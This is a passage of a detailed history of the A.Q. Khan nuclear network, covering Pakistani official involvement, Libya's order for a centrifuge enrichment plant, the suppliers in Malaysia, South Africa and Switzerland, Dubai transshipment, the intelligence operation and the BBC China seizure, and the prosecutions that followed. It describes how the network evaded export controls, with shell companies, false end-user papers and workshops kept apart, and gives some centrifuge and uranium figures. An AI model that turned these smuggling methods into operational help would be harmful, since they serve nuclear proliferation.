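The Pakistani government blamed individuals for the sales. In December 2003 the Foreign Ministry's spokesman said Pakistan had never authorised any transfers, according to the Arms Control Association. In his televised confession two months later, Khan said the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest" (Clary 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). Because Musharraf soon pardoned him in return for his cooperation, the confession is weak evidence that nobody above Khan had approved the sales.

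Khan has also given a very different account. Tertrais (2006), a researcher at the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique in Paris, reports Khan's claim that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, explicitly authorised the transfers to Iran. According to an unconfirmed press report, Khan also said that three later army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of his nuclear dealings with North Korea. Khan had an interest in accepting the blame at first and in sharing it later.

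Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network: causes and implications*, makes a fuller case for the rogue-official view, arguing that Khan acted largely outside state oversight. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes his reasoning that for the state the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small". He argues that Khan and his colleagues benefited most clearly, as shown by their bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere. Clary still faults the government, attributing Khan's freedom to how it organised and supervised its laboratories. His claim that the state had little to gain fits Iran, where the known payments came to a few million dollars, better than it fits North Korea, which supplied missiles.

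Tertrais and the IISS judge each customer separately. The evidence of official interest is substantial for Iran. Beg wanted an alliance with Tehran against American influence. Two American officials, Robert Oakley and Henry Rowen, say he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Two unnamed former Pakistani officials say that in 1989 Iranian President Hashemi Rafsanjani asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto to approve a nuclear weapons deal that Beg had started, and that she refused. Several sources describe a 1991 agreement to exchange nuclear technology for oil. Oakley, then the US ambassador, says Pakistan's president and new prime minister told Rafsanjani they would not carry it out. Beg denies having authorised any transfer.

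These talks concerned much more than Iran is known to have received. Beg spoke of an Iranian offer of $4 billion or more, while the IAEA traced two modest purchases that Iran made through brokers in Dubai. Iran made the first purchase after Zia refused its official request, and it would have had little need for brokers if he had consented. The second included goods that Libya had ordered, so the network was moving stock between customers. The IISS found no evidence that anyone had given Khan a clear order to supply Iran.

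The dates of the sales to Iran affect who might be responsible. Laufer reports that the Pakistani government said nothing went to Iran after shipments of P-1 parts between 1989 and 1991, which largely coincides with Beg's time as army chief. But Iran says it had no contact with the network in those years, and the IAEA's evidence indicates that the main deliveries took place in 1994–1996. The IISS points out that the trade grew after Beg and his ally, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, left office. Bhutto had returned as prime minister in October 1993. Some of her advisers reportedly encouraged meetings between A.Q. Khan and the Iranians, although no evidence has emerged that she approved the sales.

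State approval is more plausible for the sales to North Korea than for those to Iran. Pakistan and North Korea already had a secret arms trade, and air force planes or aircraft chartered from connected companies probably carried some of the centrifuge equipment. The IISS doubts that Khan would have traded the technology without the army's approval, since KRL had no authority over national security decisions. Tertrais writes that Washington discovered the nuclear exports in about 1998 and asked the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to stop them. Sharif reportedly promised not to transfer nuclear weapons but promised nothing more. General Jehangir Karamat, one of the army chiefs Khan named, says he knew nothing and never visited North Korea.

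The same arms trade could also have hidden a private deal. In 2000, after a foreign tip-off, Pakistani intelligence officers secretly searched a plane about to leave for North Korea to collect missiles. They found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. A secret search makes little sense if the whole leadership had approved the cargo, but the warning suggests that Khan had help from inside. He also had a personal reason to please North Korea, whose missile technology let him test the Ghauri, Pakistan's version of the No-dong, in 1998, a year before the rival Atomic Energy Commission had its own missile ready.

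There is little sign that Pakistani officials approved the offer to Iraq. Helping Saddam Hussein would have made no sense for Beg, who favoured Iran, and Tertrais thinks the offer was probably Khan's own idea. He takes a similar view of the sales to Libya, which began in 1997. According to Laufer, however, in 1999 the government advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment and listed gas centrifuges among the goods. This suggests it was willing to license such sales openly, but does not show that it approved secret ones.

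Musharraf's account makes it hard to claim that the army knew nothing after 1999. He wrote that in early 1999, as army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts had visited KRL disguised as missile engineers. He questioned Khan, who denied it. Musharraf forced Khan to retire from KRL in March 2001, and later admitted that suspicions about Khan's exports had been a critical factor. But Khan kept an official title and continued to travel abroad. Tertrais suggests that the government tolerated this because its own weapons programme still depended on Khan's suppliers.

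## 1997–2003: Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant

Khan's suppliers had begun work on their largest order by the time he lost his post at KRL in March 2001. Libya wanted a whole plant of 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, the UF6 to feed them and a workshop to make more parts, whereas Iran had bought drawings and the parts for 500 machines. The sellers also gave Libya a warhead design. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten nuclear weapons a year.

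According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, three years before the Dubai meetings with the Iranians. The official thought the work too demanding for Libya and turned him down. After further meetings between 1989 and 1991, Libya bought P-1 drawings and some components, but it received no complete machines and felt it had overpaid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya left these early contacts out of the history it gave inspectors in 2003, and the IAEA learned of them from members of the network in 2007.

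Libya renewed contact in 1995. In 1997, Khan and Tahir met the head of its nuclear programme, Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, in Istanbul, and the network delivered 20 assembled P-1s and the parts for 200 more. Two P-2s followed in September 2000 as samples. One lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from corrosion by UF6, Dawn reports, so it could not have enriched anything. Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 P-2s, later doubled the order, and also asked for the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems. The IAEA found this account consistent with the equipment, interviews, and payment and shipping documents it checked.

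Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* puts the price of the deal at $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* gives the same figure for everything Khan and his associates sold to Libya over ten years, so the price of the plant alone is unclear. Libya gave inspectors details of its payments, but their 2008 report does not include a total.

The plant also needed UF6. Libya had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981 but had no way to convert it into UF6. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of UF6 from the network and received about 2 tonnes, in September 2000 and February 2001, which would have been useful for testing the plant but too little to run it. Two tonnes of UF6 made from natural uranium contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well below the 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb.

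Tahir said Khan had told him that UF6 was shipped by air from Pakistan. The Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that inspectors also had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea. By 2008 the inspectors had traced the cylinders' route but still could not confirm where the uranium came from.

In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein think they describe a Chinese warhead of about 500 kilograms, which would have been too big for Libya's Scud missiles. Libya says it did nothing with the documents, and inspectors found no sign that it had used them.

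### From 10,000 machines to a million parts

A P-2 has about 100 different components, so 10,000 machines need about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Finishing in five years would have required about 800 parts every working day.

Khan could not fill Libya's order from Pakistan's surplus P-1s, some of which he had already sold to Iran and Libya. Few P-2s seem to have left Pakistan, and the Libyan order was 20 times the size of the Iranian one. Even the aluminium rotors for the 200 P-1s that Libya bought as parts came from Malaysia. The network therefore had to have most of the plant made, and it spread the work so that few people could tell from the part they made that it was for an enrichment plant.

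American and British investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), near Kuala Lumpur, machined stationary aluminium parts. Its contract covered 14 types of component and up to 15 per cent of the total number. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and their power supplies, using components from Europe and elsewhere. Tradefin Engineering, near Johannesburg, built the system of pipes and valves that feeds UF6 into the centrifuges and draws it off. The IAEA lists suppliers in 13 countries, including Liechtenstein and South Korea.

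The network never found anyone to make the rotor, the hardest centrifuge part to produce. Making P-2 rotors requires maraging steel and a flow-forming machine, a kind of lathe that stretches metal into a thin, seamless tube. Gulf Technical Industries, a company in Dubai, sent such a machine to Tradefin in late 2000. According to Albright and Hinderstein, Tradefin tried to make the rotors and failed. The lawyer for Johan Meyer, Tradefin's owner, said the company dropped the job because it could not get the right steel in South Africa. Meyer returned the machine in December 2001, and American officials later found it in Libya.

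The Los Angeles Times writes that the network then moved centrifuge production to Malaysia. This cannot be true of the rotors, because SCOPE made no rotating parts for the P-2 and Libya never received any.

Libya may have had to make them itself, which would have left the most difficult manufacturing to the customer with the least experience. Its order included a machine shop, code-named Project Machine Shop 1001, that was originally meant to replace broken centrifuges or add new ones. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin, a British engineer who had supplied Pakistan, planned the shop. He also said that Griffin had supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace and had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin has denied any dealings with Libya.

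### A casing's journey from Singapore to the Mediterranean

The outer casing of a P-2 is a stationary aluminium tube that holds the vacuum in which the rotor spins. Two sources make its route unusually easy to follow. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) draws on SCOPE's records and on interviews with Tahir and the factory's staff. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) is a sample of several hundred documents from the firm that sold SCOPE its metal.

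That firm, Bikar Metal Asia, was the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer. It bought aluminium from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia and sold it to SCOPE as preforms, which are tubes or rods already cut to roughly the right shape. One delivery note lists a tube 2.3 metres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168 millimetres. SCOPE made two casings from each tube of this size.

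Such a tube weighs a little over 80 kilograms, so 10,000 casings would need about 400 tonnes of aluminium. The police found that SCOPE had bought 300 tonnes, which also had to cover its other components. Either SCOPE was making only part of Libya's order or the rest of the metal was still to come.

Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had placed at SCOPE as a technical consultant, supervised the work. His father Friedrich and brother Marco helped supply the machine tools, including computer-controlled lathes from Britain and France. At Tinner's request, SCOPE sent Bikar 15 drawings that showed defects in the tubes, and in March 2002 Bikar asked its Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the deliveries were poor. Tinner later said he had falsified some centrifuge components, but the Institute for Science and International Security notes that his complaints about the metal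 in 2002 suggest he wanted the parts to work at the time.

SCOPE packed the finished parts in wooden boxes bearing its logo and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million. According to the police, all four shipments went to Aryash Trading Company. But the police also found a delivery note from August 2002, four months before the first of these shipments, so the count may be incomplete. The goods on that note were addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but SCOPE had sent them to another Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Tinner's instructions.

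In Dubai, Tahir sold the parts to Libya through SMB Computers, his family's company, and changed the paperwork to describe them as "used machinery", according to Time. The boxes in the last shipment still carried SCOPE's logo when they left Dubai. Tahir had five containers loaded for Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China, but Italian officials seized them at Taranto in October 2003.

The police listed 25,442 parts of nine types from the containers. These included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

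Other parts took longer routes. In November 2001 SCOPE's predecessor, Prisma Wibawa, bought aluminium from Bikar for centrifuge motor housings and had Bikar send it to Kirag, a Swiss workshop. The finished housings went to Turkey, where another part of the network installed the motors, so nobody at Kirag needed to see one.

### The pipework from South Africa

Tahir found the South African suppliers through Gotthard Lerch, Khan's long-standing German supplier. Lerch was an old friend and business partner of Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg. Wisser told the police that he met Tahir and Lerch at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked whether Wisser's firm could make some pipework, and when Wisser said it no longer did such work, Tahir offered him a finder's fee. Wisser was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the money.

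Mail & Guardian (2006) reports that, according to the charge sheet, Wisser had already travelled to Dubai in July 1999 for technical discussions with Lerch and others. If so, he knew more at the dinner than he admitted.

Wisser took the job to Meyer, whom he knew from South Africa's old nuclear programme. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer complained, and Wisser lent him Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer at Krisch, to improve them and help supervise the work. By May 2003 Meyer's factory held a two-storey steel structure built to control the flow of UF6 through 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of the number Libya had ordered. Meyer's workers tested it, took it apart and packed it in 11 freight containers, in the order needed for unpacking. The containers were still in the factory when the police arrived in September 2004.

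A South African official valued the 200 tonnes of equipment at about $33 million. Wisser said in a statement that Meyer received only 38 million rand, about 5 million euros at the rate Mail & Guardian uses, and that he himself earned a commission of a million euros. Including SCOPE's $3.4 million, the two main known workshops received only about a tenth of the deal's reported price. Tahir also had to pay other suppliers and shipping costs, but the organisers still had a large margin.

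### What the suppliers knew

| Person or firm | Country | What they supplied | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir, SMB Group | United Arab Emirates | Orders, payments and shipping | The purpose and the customer |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Valves, other centrifuge parts and machine tools | The purpose; he had worked with Khan since 1975 |
| Marco Tinner, Traco | Switzerland | Machine tools for SCOPE | Accepted charges of supplying Libya's programme |
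| Urs Tinner | Switzerland, working in Malaysia | Supervision of production at SCOPE | The purpose, which he hid from SCOPE's staff |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany, living in Switzerland | Contacts and technical advice for the South African work | Almost certainly the purpose |
| Peter Griffin | Britain, living in France | Allegedly plans and equipment for Machine Shop 1001 | Disputed; he denies dealing with Libya |
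| Gunas Jireh | Turkey | Allegedly aluminium castings and a dynamo | Unclear |
| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Allegedly electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | Unclear; he had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s |
| Gerhard Wisser, Krisch Engineering | South Africa | The contract with Tradefin | The purpose, as he admitted in court |
| Daniel Geiges, Krisch Engineering | South Africa | Improved drawings and supervision | At least that the work might be illegal |
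| Johan Meyer, Tradefin | South Africa | Pipework for UF6 | The purpose, but probably not the customer |
| Bikar Metal Asia | Singapore | Aluminium | No evidence that it knew the purpose |
| SCOPE | Malaysia | 14 types of aluminium part | Probably deceived |

Tahir and the Tinners knew what they were selling. Tahir attended the meetings with the Libyans, and the Tinners accepted charges of supplying Libya's weapons programme in a plea bargain, as Dawn's *Swiss nuke smugglers who aided CIA avoid more jail* reports. Lerch had sold vacuum equipment to Pakistan's programme and tried to sell centrifuge designs, so he probably knew the UF6 pipework was for uranium enrichment.

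Wisser at first said that Tahir had described the pipework as part of a refinery in the United Arab Emirates, and added, "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that." He also claimed that he had taken the equipment for a water purification plant, which a magistrate doubted because Wisser had experience in the nuclear industry. In September 2007 he pleaded guilty and admitted working with Khan, Tahir and Lerch, according to US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007).

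Meyer avoided knowing who the customer was. He admitted in a sworn statement that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, and his lawyer said he knew it would enrich uranium "somewhere". Tahir refused to meet Meyer and made Wisser pass on Meyer's requests for payment. When two men who said they were Egyptians came to inspect the system in May 2003, Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive it. They never answered, and he packed it for shipment anyway. According to Wisser, Meyer was alarmed soon afterwards to find that a payment had come from Libya.

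Geiges considered reporting the work and decided against it. He told the journalist Steve Coll, as quoted in Perkovich (2006), *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, that he was three years from retirement and that "rocking the boat at that stage was simply not an option". He feared that he would lose his job and part of his pension, and would look foolish if someone found a way to make the project legal. This account is hard to reconcile with his claim that he thought the project was a water purification plant.

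After two years he realised that the customers must be in the Middle East. He told himself that the plant would make only enough material for one bomb a year, so its owners would need about 200 years to catch up with Israel. He based this on an output of five grams an hour, which he said came to just under 24 kilograms a year, though it comes to nearly 44.

Griffin defended his sales to Pakistan on broader grounds. He told Coll that the world would be safer if every country had "a big stick" than if only a few did, and that the nuclear powers wanted to keep the technology for their own profit. These remarks were about Pakistan, so they do not show that he knowingly supplied Libya. Perkovich thinks the central suppliers were motivated mainly by greed, and that the unequal treatment of nuclear and non-nuclear states gave them a convenient excuse.

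The evidence against Griffin over Libya comes largely from Tahir. The police also found a note, dated March 2001 and allegedly signed by Griffin, that recommended machinery for the Malaysian factory, including a model that Urs Tinner later installed. Accounts differ on who owned Gulf Technical Industries. The Los Angeles Times, citing Malaysian police records, reports that Griffin set it up and his son ran it, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005) calls Tahir its controlling shareholder.

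Tahir was not a reliable witness. He dated his work for Khan from 1994 or 1995, but he had reportedly attended the first meetings with the Iranians in 1987. He also told the police that Lerch had tried to get pipes from South Africa and failed, although the finished pipework was in Meyer's factory. His claims about the two Turkish businessmen deserve the same caution. He said Alguadis's voltage regulators reached Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure of the BBC China, but he did not establish what either man thought the goods were for.

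SCOPE is the hardest case to judge. Its staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tinner took back each drawing when they finished the part and wiped the drawings from the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003 with the hard disk and his own personnel file. He would have had little reason to do this if the staff had known what the parts were for. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear agencies later looked at photographs of the seized parts and could not say for certain that they were centrifuge parts.

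But the police had a reason to be lenient with the company, because the largest shareholder in its parent group was Kamaluddin Abdullah, the prime minister's son. His father, however, publicly told investigators to proceed without favour. American and European officials disagreed with the police and said the parts had few uses outside enrichment, according to Taipei Times (2004).

SCOPE's managers also had reason to ask questions. The company had no production facility until 2001, the year Tahir brought his proposal, and Tahir's consultant installed much of the machinery. The consultant also removed the drawings and changed the address on a delivery. An American exporter that ignored such signs might have trouble claiming ignorance under BIS's definition of knowledge. But Albright and Hinderstein, who had no stake in protecting the company, also concluded that its owners seemed unaware of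 the network.

SCOPE's spokeswoman said in February 2004 that the company would have no reason to turn down a similar order. She said its engineers were there to mill and cut metal and lacked the expertise to know what the parts were for.

Bikar's position is less certain. The police wrote that the metal SCOPE bought was not under export control, and named two common grades of aluminium. But an invoice from June 2002 also lists tubes of a stronger alloy, 7075, for P-1 rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that such tubes are on international control lists and usually need a licence. Bikar and SCOPE corresponded openly about the orders. This suggests that Bikar's staff did not think they had anything to hide, but it does not show that they checked the rules.

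### What Dubai and Malaysia made possible

Khan went to Dubai 41 times from 1999 on, according to the Pakistani government, and kept a penthouse there. The city attracted business with its free zone, where traders can unload, store, repack and re-export goods without most of the duties and formalities that apply to ordinary imports. Albright and Hinderstein write that most of the items inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once, and that the free zone still had few meaningful controls in 2005.

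Dubai was a believable destination for oil and gas equipment from a supplier in Malaysia or Turkey. The supplier's paperwork covered the shipment only as far as Dubai, often with a false end-user certificate, and separate papers covered the onward shipment. The Malaysian police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya. Investigators had to find those separate papers in Dubai, where the firm named on them might no longer exist. A former colleague of Khan's told Time that Khan would set up dozens of shell companies for a shipment, each no more than "a fax machine and an empty office", and close them once the deal was done.

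The network also used Dubai as a warehouse. When the UN embargo stopped Libya from collecting its first order, the network could store the goods there and later sell some of them to Iran, which it could not have done if it had shipped straight to the customer.

Malaysia had skilled machinists and could import modern machine tools, but until 2010 it had no strategic-trade law requiring licences to export dual-use goods. Its Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover centrifuge components. Malaysia had also not signed the Additional Protocol, which obliges governments to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment to inspectors.

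The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They also argued, wrongly, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover centrifuge parts. Article III forbids members to supply equipment specially designed to make bomb material unless the material will be under international inspection. But the treaty binds governments, and Malaysia had never turned this duty into a law that applied to companies.

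A licensing law might not have stopped the parts. Tinner would have described them as oil and gas equipment, and Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify them with confidence even after the seizure. But the law would have given SCOPE's managers a legal reason to ask about the end user, and officials could have compared the answers with foreign intelligence.

Unlike Malaysia, South Africa made it a crime to manufacture Tradefin's pipework without a permit. The pipework was on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, according to *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation*, a South African government statement by Abdul Minty. Meyer still built it over three years in an open part of his factory, where visitors could see it. South Africa and Turkey both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership helped the smugglers,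 because firms in those countries could import from other members with almost no checks on what they did with the goods.

The law did affect what the authorities could do once they knew. South African police arrested Meyer the day after they searched his factory. Malaysia's police chief said in February 2004 that Tahir was not in custody because he had broken no Malaysian law, and that he was free to leave the country.

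## 2000–2009: how the network was penetrated, exposed and punished

The Malaysian police began investigating SCOPE in November 2003, after American and British officials brought them evidence from the ship BBC China. American and British intelligence services had known since 2000 that the network was supplying Libya. By about March 2002 the British also knew of a factory in Malaysia, some months before the first delivery the police could document.

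### Sources inside the network

During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional signs that Khan was discussing sales abroad. By April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had linked him to deliveries of enrichment equipment, probably to Libya. In September it warned that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. The Americans had also learned of the shipments to Libya by 2000, according to *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a report by a US presidential commission on intelligence. They later discovered that the network had also supplied Libya with a nuclear weapon design.

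The commission found that satellites and other technical means had contributed little to what the agencies knew about Libya's nuclear programme. It credited the penetration of the network, which George Tenet, the CIA's director, called "operational daring", but kept the details classified.

The best-known source was reportedly Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who supervised production at SCOPE. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA had recruited Tinner and timed the seizure of the ship to coincide with his departure from Malaysia. Tinner left in the month of the seizure, which fits this account. He may have taken the factory's hard disk to hide evidence from the police, to deliver it to the CIA, or both.

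The date when Urs Tinner began to help is less clear. StrategyPage's *Swiss Spies Stick It To Iran* (2012) claims that he, his father and his brother worked for the CIA from 2001 and fed the network subtly defective parts. His complaints about faulty aluminium in 2002 are evidence against the sabotage claim, although an informer would also have needed to look like a conscientious supervisor.

James Lawler, a CIA officer until 2005, has given the fullest account from inside the agency. He led what the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas calls the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Takedown Team. In an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, he said he had concluded in the 1990s that to defeat proliferators he had to become one. The CIA set up front companies abroad that posed as sellers of nuclear-related equipment and supplied goods it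 had tampered with. At most ten people at headquarters worked on the operation full time.

Lawler's memory for numbers is doubtful. He said the BBC China was carrying hundreds of thousands of nuclear components, but the Malaysian police listed 25,442. The effect of the sabotage is also hard to check, because a sabotaged part looks much like a badly made one. Iran was complaining about poor components in the 1990s, and Pakistan's worn-out machines were enough to explain those faults.

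Lawler admits the CIA was "very slow" to see that Khan had become a seller. Corera blames European governments even more. In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a transcript of a Carnegie Council talk, he says their security services tapped the phones of Khan's suppliers and monitored their order books. One supplier told Corera he knew someone was watching every deal he did with Khan. Yet the services missed the sales to other countries.

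### Whether to keep watching

By 2002 the agencies knew enough to disrupt the network, but American and British officials disagreed about how. According to Corera, they considered blowing up some of the plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, whose help Washington needed against al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks. The officials also had to find a way to stop all the suppliers at once and to convince other governments that their intelligence was sound.

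The British delayed action so that their agencies could trace the rest of the network and learn what Khan was selling to other countries. A raid on one workshop would have warned all the others. Ten suppliers would still have been free and had the drawings, so Khan could have placed the order again elsewhere.

Waiting, however, allowed the network to continue its deliveries. Libya received its P-2 samples, its UF6 and the warhead documents after April 2000, and SCOPE sent at least three shipments to Dubai before the one the Italians seized. North Korea may have been receiving equipment in the same years. The warhead documents were probably the worst loss, since inspectors could later remove the hardware from Libya but could not be sure that nobody had copied the papers.

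American estimates made the delay look even more dangerous than it was. In 1999 analysts thought Libya might have a weapon by 2015. Two years later they brought the date forward to 2007, after learning how much foreign help Libya was getting. *Case Study* calls the 2007 date unrealistic. It says the agencies knew a great deal about what Libya was buying but little about whether its engineers could make it work, and that analysts often treated the purchases as proof of ability.

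By January 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee was particularly worried about Libya's progress, and the British came to think it was too dangerous to let Khan continue. Despite the long surveillance, Johan Meyer's pipework stayed in his South African factory for almost a year after the seizure.

### The BBC China

According to officials cited in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, American and British intelligence discovered in late September 2003 that the BBC China, the German-owned freighter taking SCOPE's last shipment from Dubai to Libya, was carrying centrifuge parts. *From the Shores of Tripoli*, an account of the negotiations with Libya, says the Americans tracked the ship for nearly a year. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Americans were already interested in the ship for some other reason.

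They told the German government, which contacted the shipowner shortly after the freighter cleared the Suez Canal. The owner instructed the captain to change course, and a US Navy ship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Because the owner cooperated, nobody had to board a German ship by force on the high seas.

The BBC China docked at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October, when it was less than two days from Libya. According to Daniel Salisbury's RUSI article *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted, the crew unloaded them, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse nearby.

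The numbers mattered because, according to American officials, the ship's manifest did not list the cargo. A customs officer checking documents in Taranto would have had no reason to open those five containers.

But the officials could find only what their sources had told them about. The ship also carried another container of P-2 parts, which workshops in Turkey had assembled. Mail & Guardian quotes the IAEA as reporting that this container reached Libya in March 2004, "having escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the ship. The newspaper writes that the BBC China carried the container on to Libya, but this doesn't explain why a two-day journey took five months. Libya quickly reported the delivery to inspectors, according to Business Recorder. If the tip had come from someone at the Malaysian factory, that would explain why the officials missed the Turkish parts, since the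 network kept its workshops separate.

The governments kept the seizure secret for almost three months. Tenet later wrote that they were delighted but reluctant to make too much of it. In private, the Americans and British could show the parts to Libyan or Pakistani officials to prove how much they knew without exposing an informer.

### Why Libya gave up its programme

Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. A very small group ran the talks under White House direction, and a senior CIA officer dealt with Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service. According to *From the Shores of Tripoli*, by October Libya had still not admitted having any banned weapons. It had agreed in principle to let experts visit some sites but had set no date.

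The Arms Control Association reports that the first team arrived later that month and a second in early December. Lawler says that the Libyans conceded that they had a nuclear programme when American negotiators presented the seized material. Tenet recalled that when the CIA said Khan's price was $100 million, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

On 19 December Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Early in 2004 inspectors removed centrifuges, UF6, the warhead documents and an entire uranium conversion facility, and took them to the United States.

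Officials in the Bush administration disagreed about how much the seizure contributed to Libya's disarmament. According to Dawn, one told reporters that it appeared to have sped up the talks, while another said it was hard to reach a definite conclusion. *Case Study*, by contrast, calls the proof on the ship a critical factor. William Tobey, who worked on the case at the National Security Council, argues in *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018) that such intelligence persuaded the Libyans they were unlikely to succeed against opponents who seemed to know everything. All of these judgements come from the American government or people who worked for it, and they credit an American success.

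The Iraq war is another possible explanation. The talks opened just as the United States prepared to overthrow a government it accused of hiding such weapons. *From the Shores of Tripoli* adds that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, lost interest as American forces became bogged down, as one would expect if fear had been driving him. But Libya was still expecting the BBC China's cargo six months after the fall of Baghdad, whereas a thoroughly frightened government would have stopped buying centrifuges.

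Libya had also wanted to end its isolation since well before the war. The United States and the UN had imposed sanctions over terrorism, including the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Washington Monthly traces a thaw to 1998, when Tenet and his deputy flew to Jeddah to meet Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador to Washington. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, and lifted them in September 2003. American sanctions remained, so Gaddafi still stood to gain from better relations with Washington.

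*They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the pressure on Libya that relies largely on Libyan statements, argues that Libya resisted until 1998 because it correctly believed that the United States wanted to remove Gaddafi. A ruler has no reason to disarm under threat if he expects to be attacked anyway. On this view, agreement became possible only after the United States had stopped trying to remove Gaddafi and could promise to leave him in power.

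Libya's wish for better relations with the West does not explain why it gave up the centrifuges in particular, because it had ordered them while already trying to mend those relations. It could do both as long as the programme stayed secret, which the seizure made impossible. The seizure also fits the timing better than the alternatives do, since Libya had stalled over inspections for months and then let in the first team within weeks of losing the cargo.

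Gaddafi was therefore probably ready for some kind of bargain before October 2003, and the seizure forced him to include the nuclear programme in it. He also had little to lose by giving the programme up. *Case Study* lists its lack of progress as a possible motive, and Salisbury notes that much of the equipment had barely been unpacked.

### Khan's confession and pardon

Tenet had confronted Musharraf with the evidence against Khan in a New York hotel room in September 2003, before the seizure. Lawler says Musharraf responded by swearing to kill Khan. Musharraf is unlikely to have been entirely surprised, since he had removed Khan from KRL in 2001 partly because of suspicions about his exports. After the meeting, he left Khan free for another four months.

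Outside pressure grew in the meantime. That September the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help it trace the origins of Iran's centrifuges, a request that Albright and Hinderstein read as aimed at Pakistan. Libya's disclosures in December made denial much harder. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled phoning Musharraf in early 2004 to warn him that Washington would publish its information within a few weeks. Powell said Khan was in custody soon afterwards.

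On 4 February 2004 Khan apologised on Pakistani television and took responsibility for the sales. He spoke in English, which most Pakistanis do not understand, so the statement was probably meant at least partly for foreign governments. Musharraf pardoned him the next day on condition that he cooperated with investigators, and confined him to his house in Islamabad. Corera describes the outcome as a deal in which Khan confessed and Pakistan agreed not to hand him over to anyone, particularly the Americans.

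Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person. It allowed the IAEA to send written questions and passed on some information, but Albright and Hinderstein thought this a poor substitute, because an investigator cannot press a witness in writing when he gives a vague or false answer. The arrangement also protected Khan's superiors, since a trial or an open interview would have given him a chance to name the generals who, he later claimed, had known about his dealings.

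The United States had leverage over Pakistan but, as in the 1980s, had a more urgent use for it. Albright and Hinderstein complained in 2005 that the US government had not shown that it considered unravelling the Pakistani side of the network as important as keeping Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. By then Pakistan had detained many people over the affair but prosecuted none. In February 2009 a court in Islamabad lifted Khan's house arrest. He died in 2021.

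### The prosecutions

Investigations spread to at least ten countries outside Pakistan, but few led to a conviction, and even fewer led to much time in prison after the verdict.

| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Conditional pardon; house arrest, 2004–2009 |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Detention without trial, 2004–2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Illegal manufacture of and trade in enrichment equipment | 18 years, suspended (2007) |
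| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Illegal manufacture of and trade in enrichment equipment | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Similar charges, which prosecutors withdrew | No sentence; he became a state witness |
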